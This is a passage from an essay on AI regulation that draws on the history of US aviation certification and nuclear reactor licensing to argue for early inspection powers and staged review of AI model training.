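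On the other view, regulators in older industries learned by regulating. The history of American aviation supports this. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, with the support of an industry that wanted the public to trust flying, and the Department of Commerce approved its first aircraft design the next year. Officials did not yet understand how wooden wings aged. In March 1931, a Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas, killing all eight people on board. Moisture had probably weakened the glue inside the wing, where inspectors could not see it. The department grounded aircraft of that type until their owners had opened and checked the wings, and airlines soon moved to metal designs.

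The Fokker crashed even though it had a certificate. Because the department knew which aircraft were flying and could ground them, this single accident led to checks across the fleet.

Nuclear regulators also acted before they knew enough to judge safety. In 1956, the US Atomic Energy Commission licensed a company to build an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own advisers had found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run safely there. The company could build while research continued, but needed a full finding of safety before it could operate the reactor. The Supreme Court upheld this two-step licensing in 1961, but Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the momentum would be on its side. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the Detroit reactor and some of the fuel melted,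 though nobody was hurt.

AI regulators who gave separate permission for training and release would face the pressure Douglas described, since a developer may have spent billions by the time it asks to release the model. Regulators could reduce this pressure by reviewing the model at several points during training, before the developer has spent most of the money.

The same commission's rules on emergency cooling show how regulation can produce knowledge. By 1971, it had licensed several large reactors that relied on emergency water to prevent a meltdown if a main pipe broke. In small-scale tests in Idaho, much of the water escaped through the break instead of reaching the core. The commission issued temporary rules, held more than a year of hearings and in 1973 required designers to show, using cautious assumptions, that the metal around the fuel would stay below about 1,200 °C. Larger experiments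 from 1978 onwards found temperatures well under the limit. The rule had given researchers a precise claim to test, but reactors had run for years before anyone knew the cooling was good enough.

These cases support early regulation more than early certification. Regulators learned because they could inspect aircraft, demand tests and stop an aircraft from flying, even while their technical standards were still poor. The history suggests starting with examiners, whereas the US hazard-scale paper starts with its scale and states that without standards "nothing else works". Examiners could check whether a company follows its own rules, collect reports of near misses, and find out which measurements predict trouble. Agencies could then base the hazard levels on those findings.

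Learning from accidents was also tolerable in aviation in 1931, which may not be true for AI. The crash killed eight people, and its lesson still applied to the next aircraft because the wings were similar. Regulators who fear a much larger first accident have good reason to stop a dangerous activity before they can measure its risk precisely, and they must already have the power to do so.

Early nuclear regulators had another advantage, because government laboratories had built the first reactors and the government already understood the technology. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), Baroness Alexander of Cleveden contrasted this with AI, which private companies are developing. A government that wants to learn by regulating AI therefore needs a legal right to inspect those companies and enough people who understand what they find.
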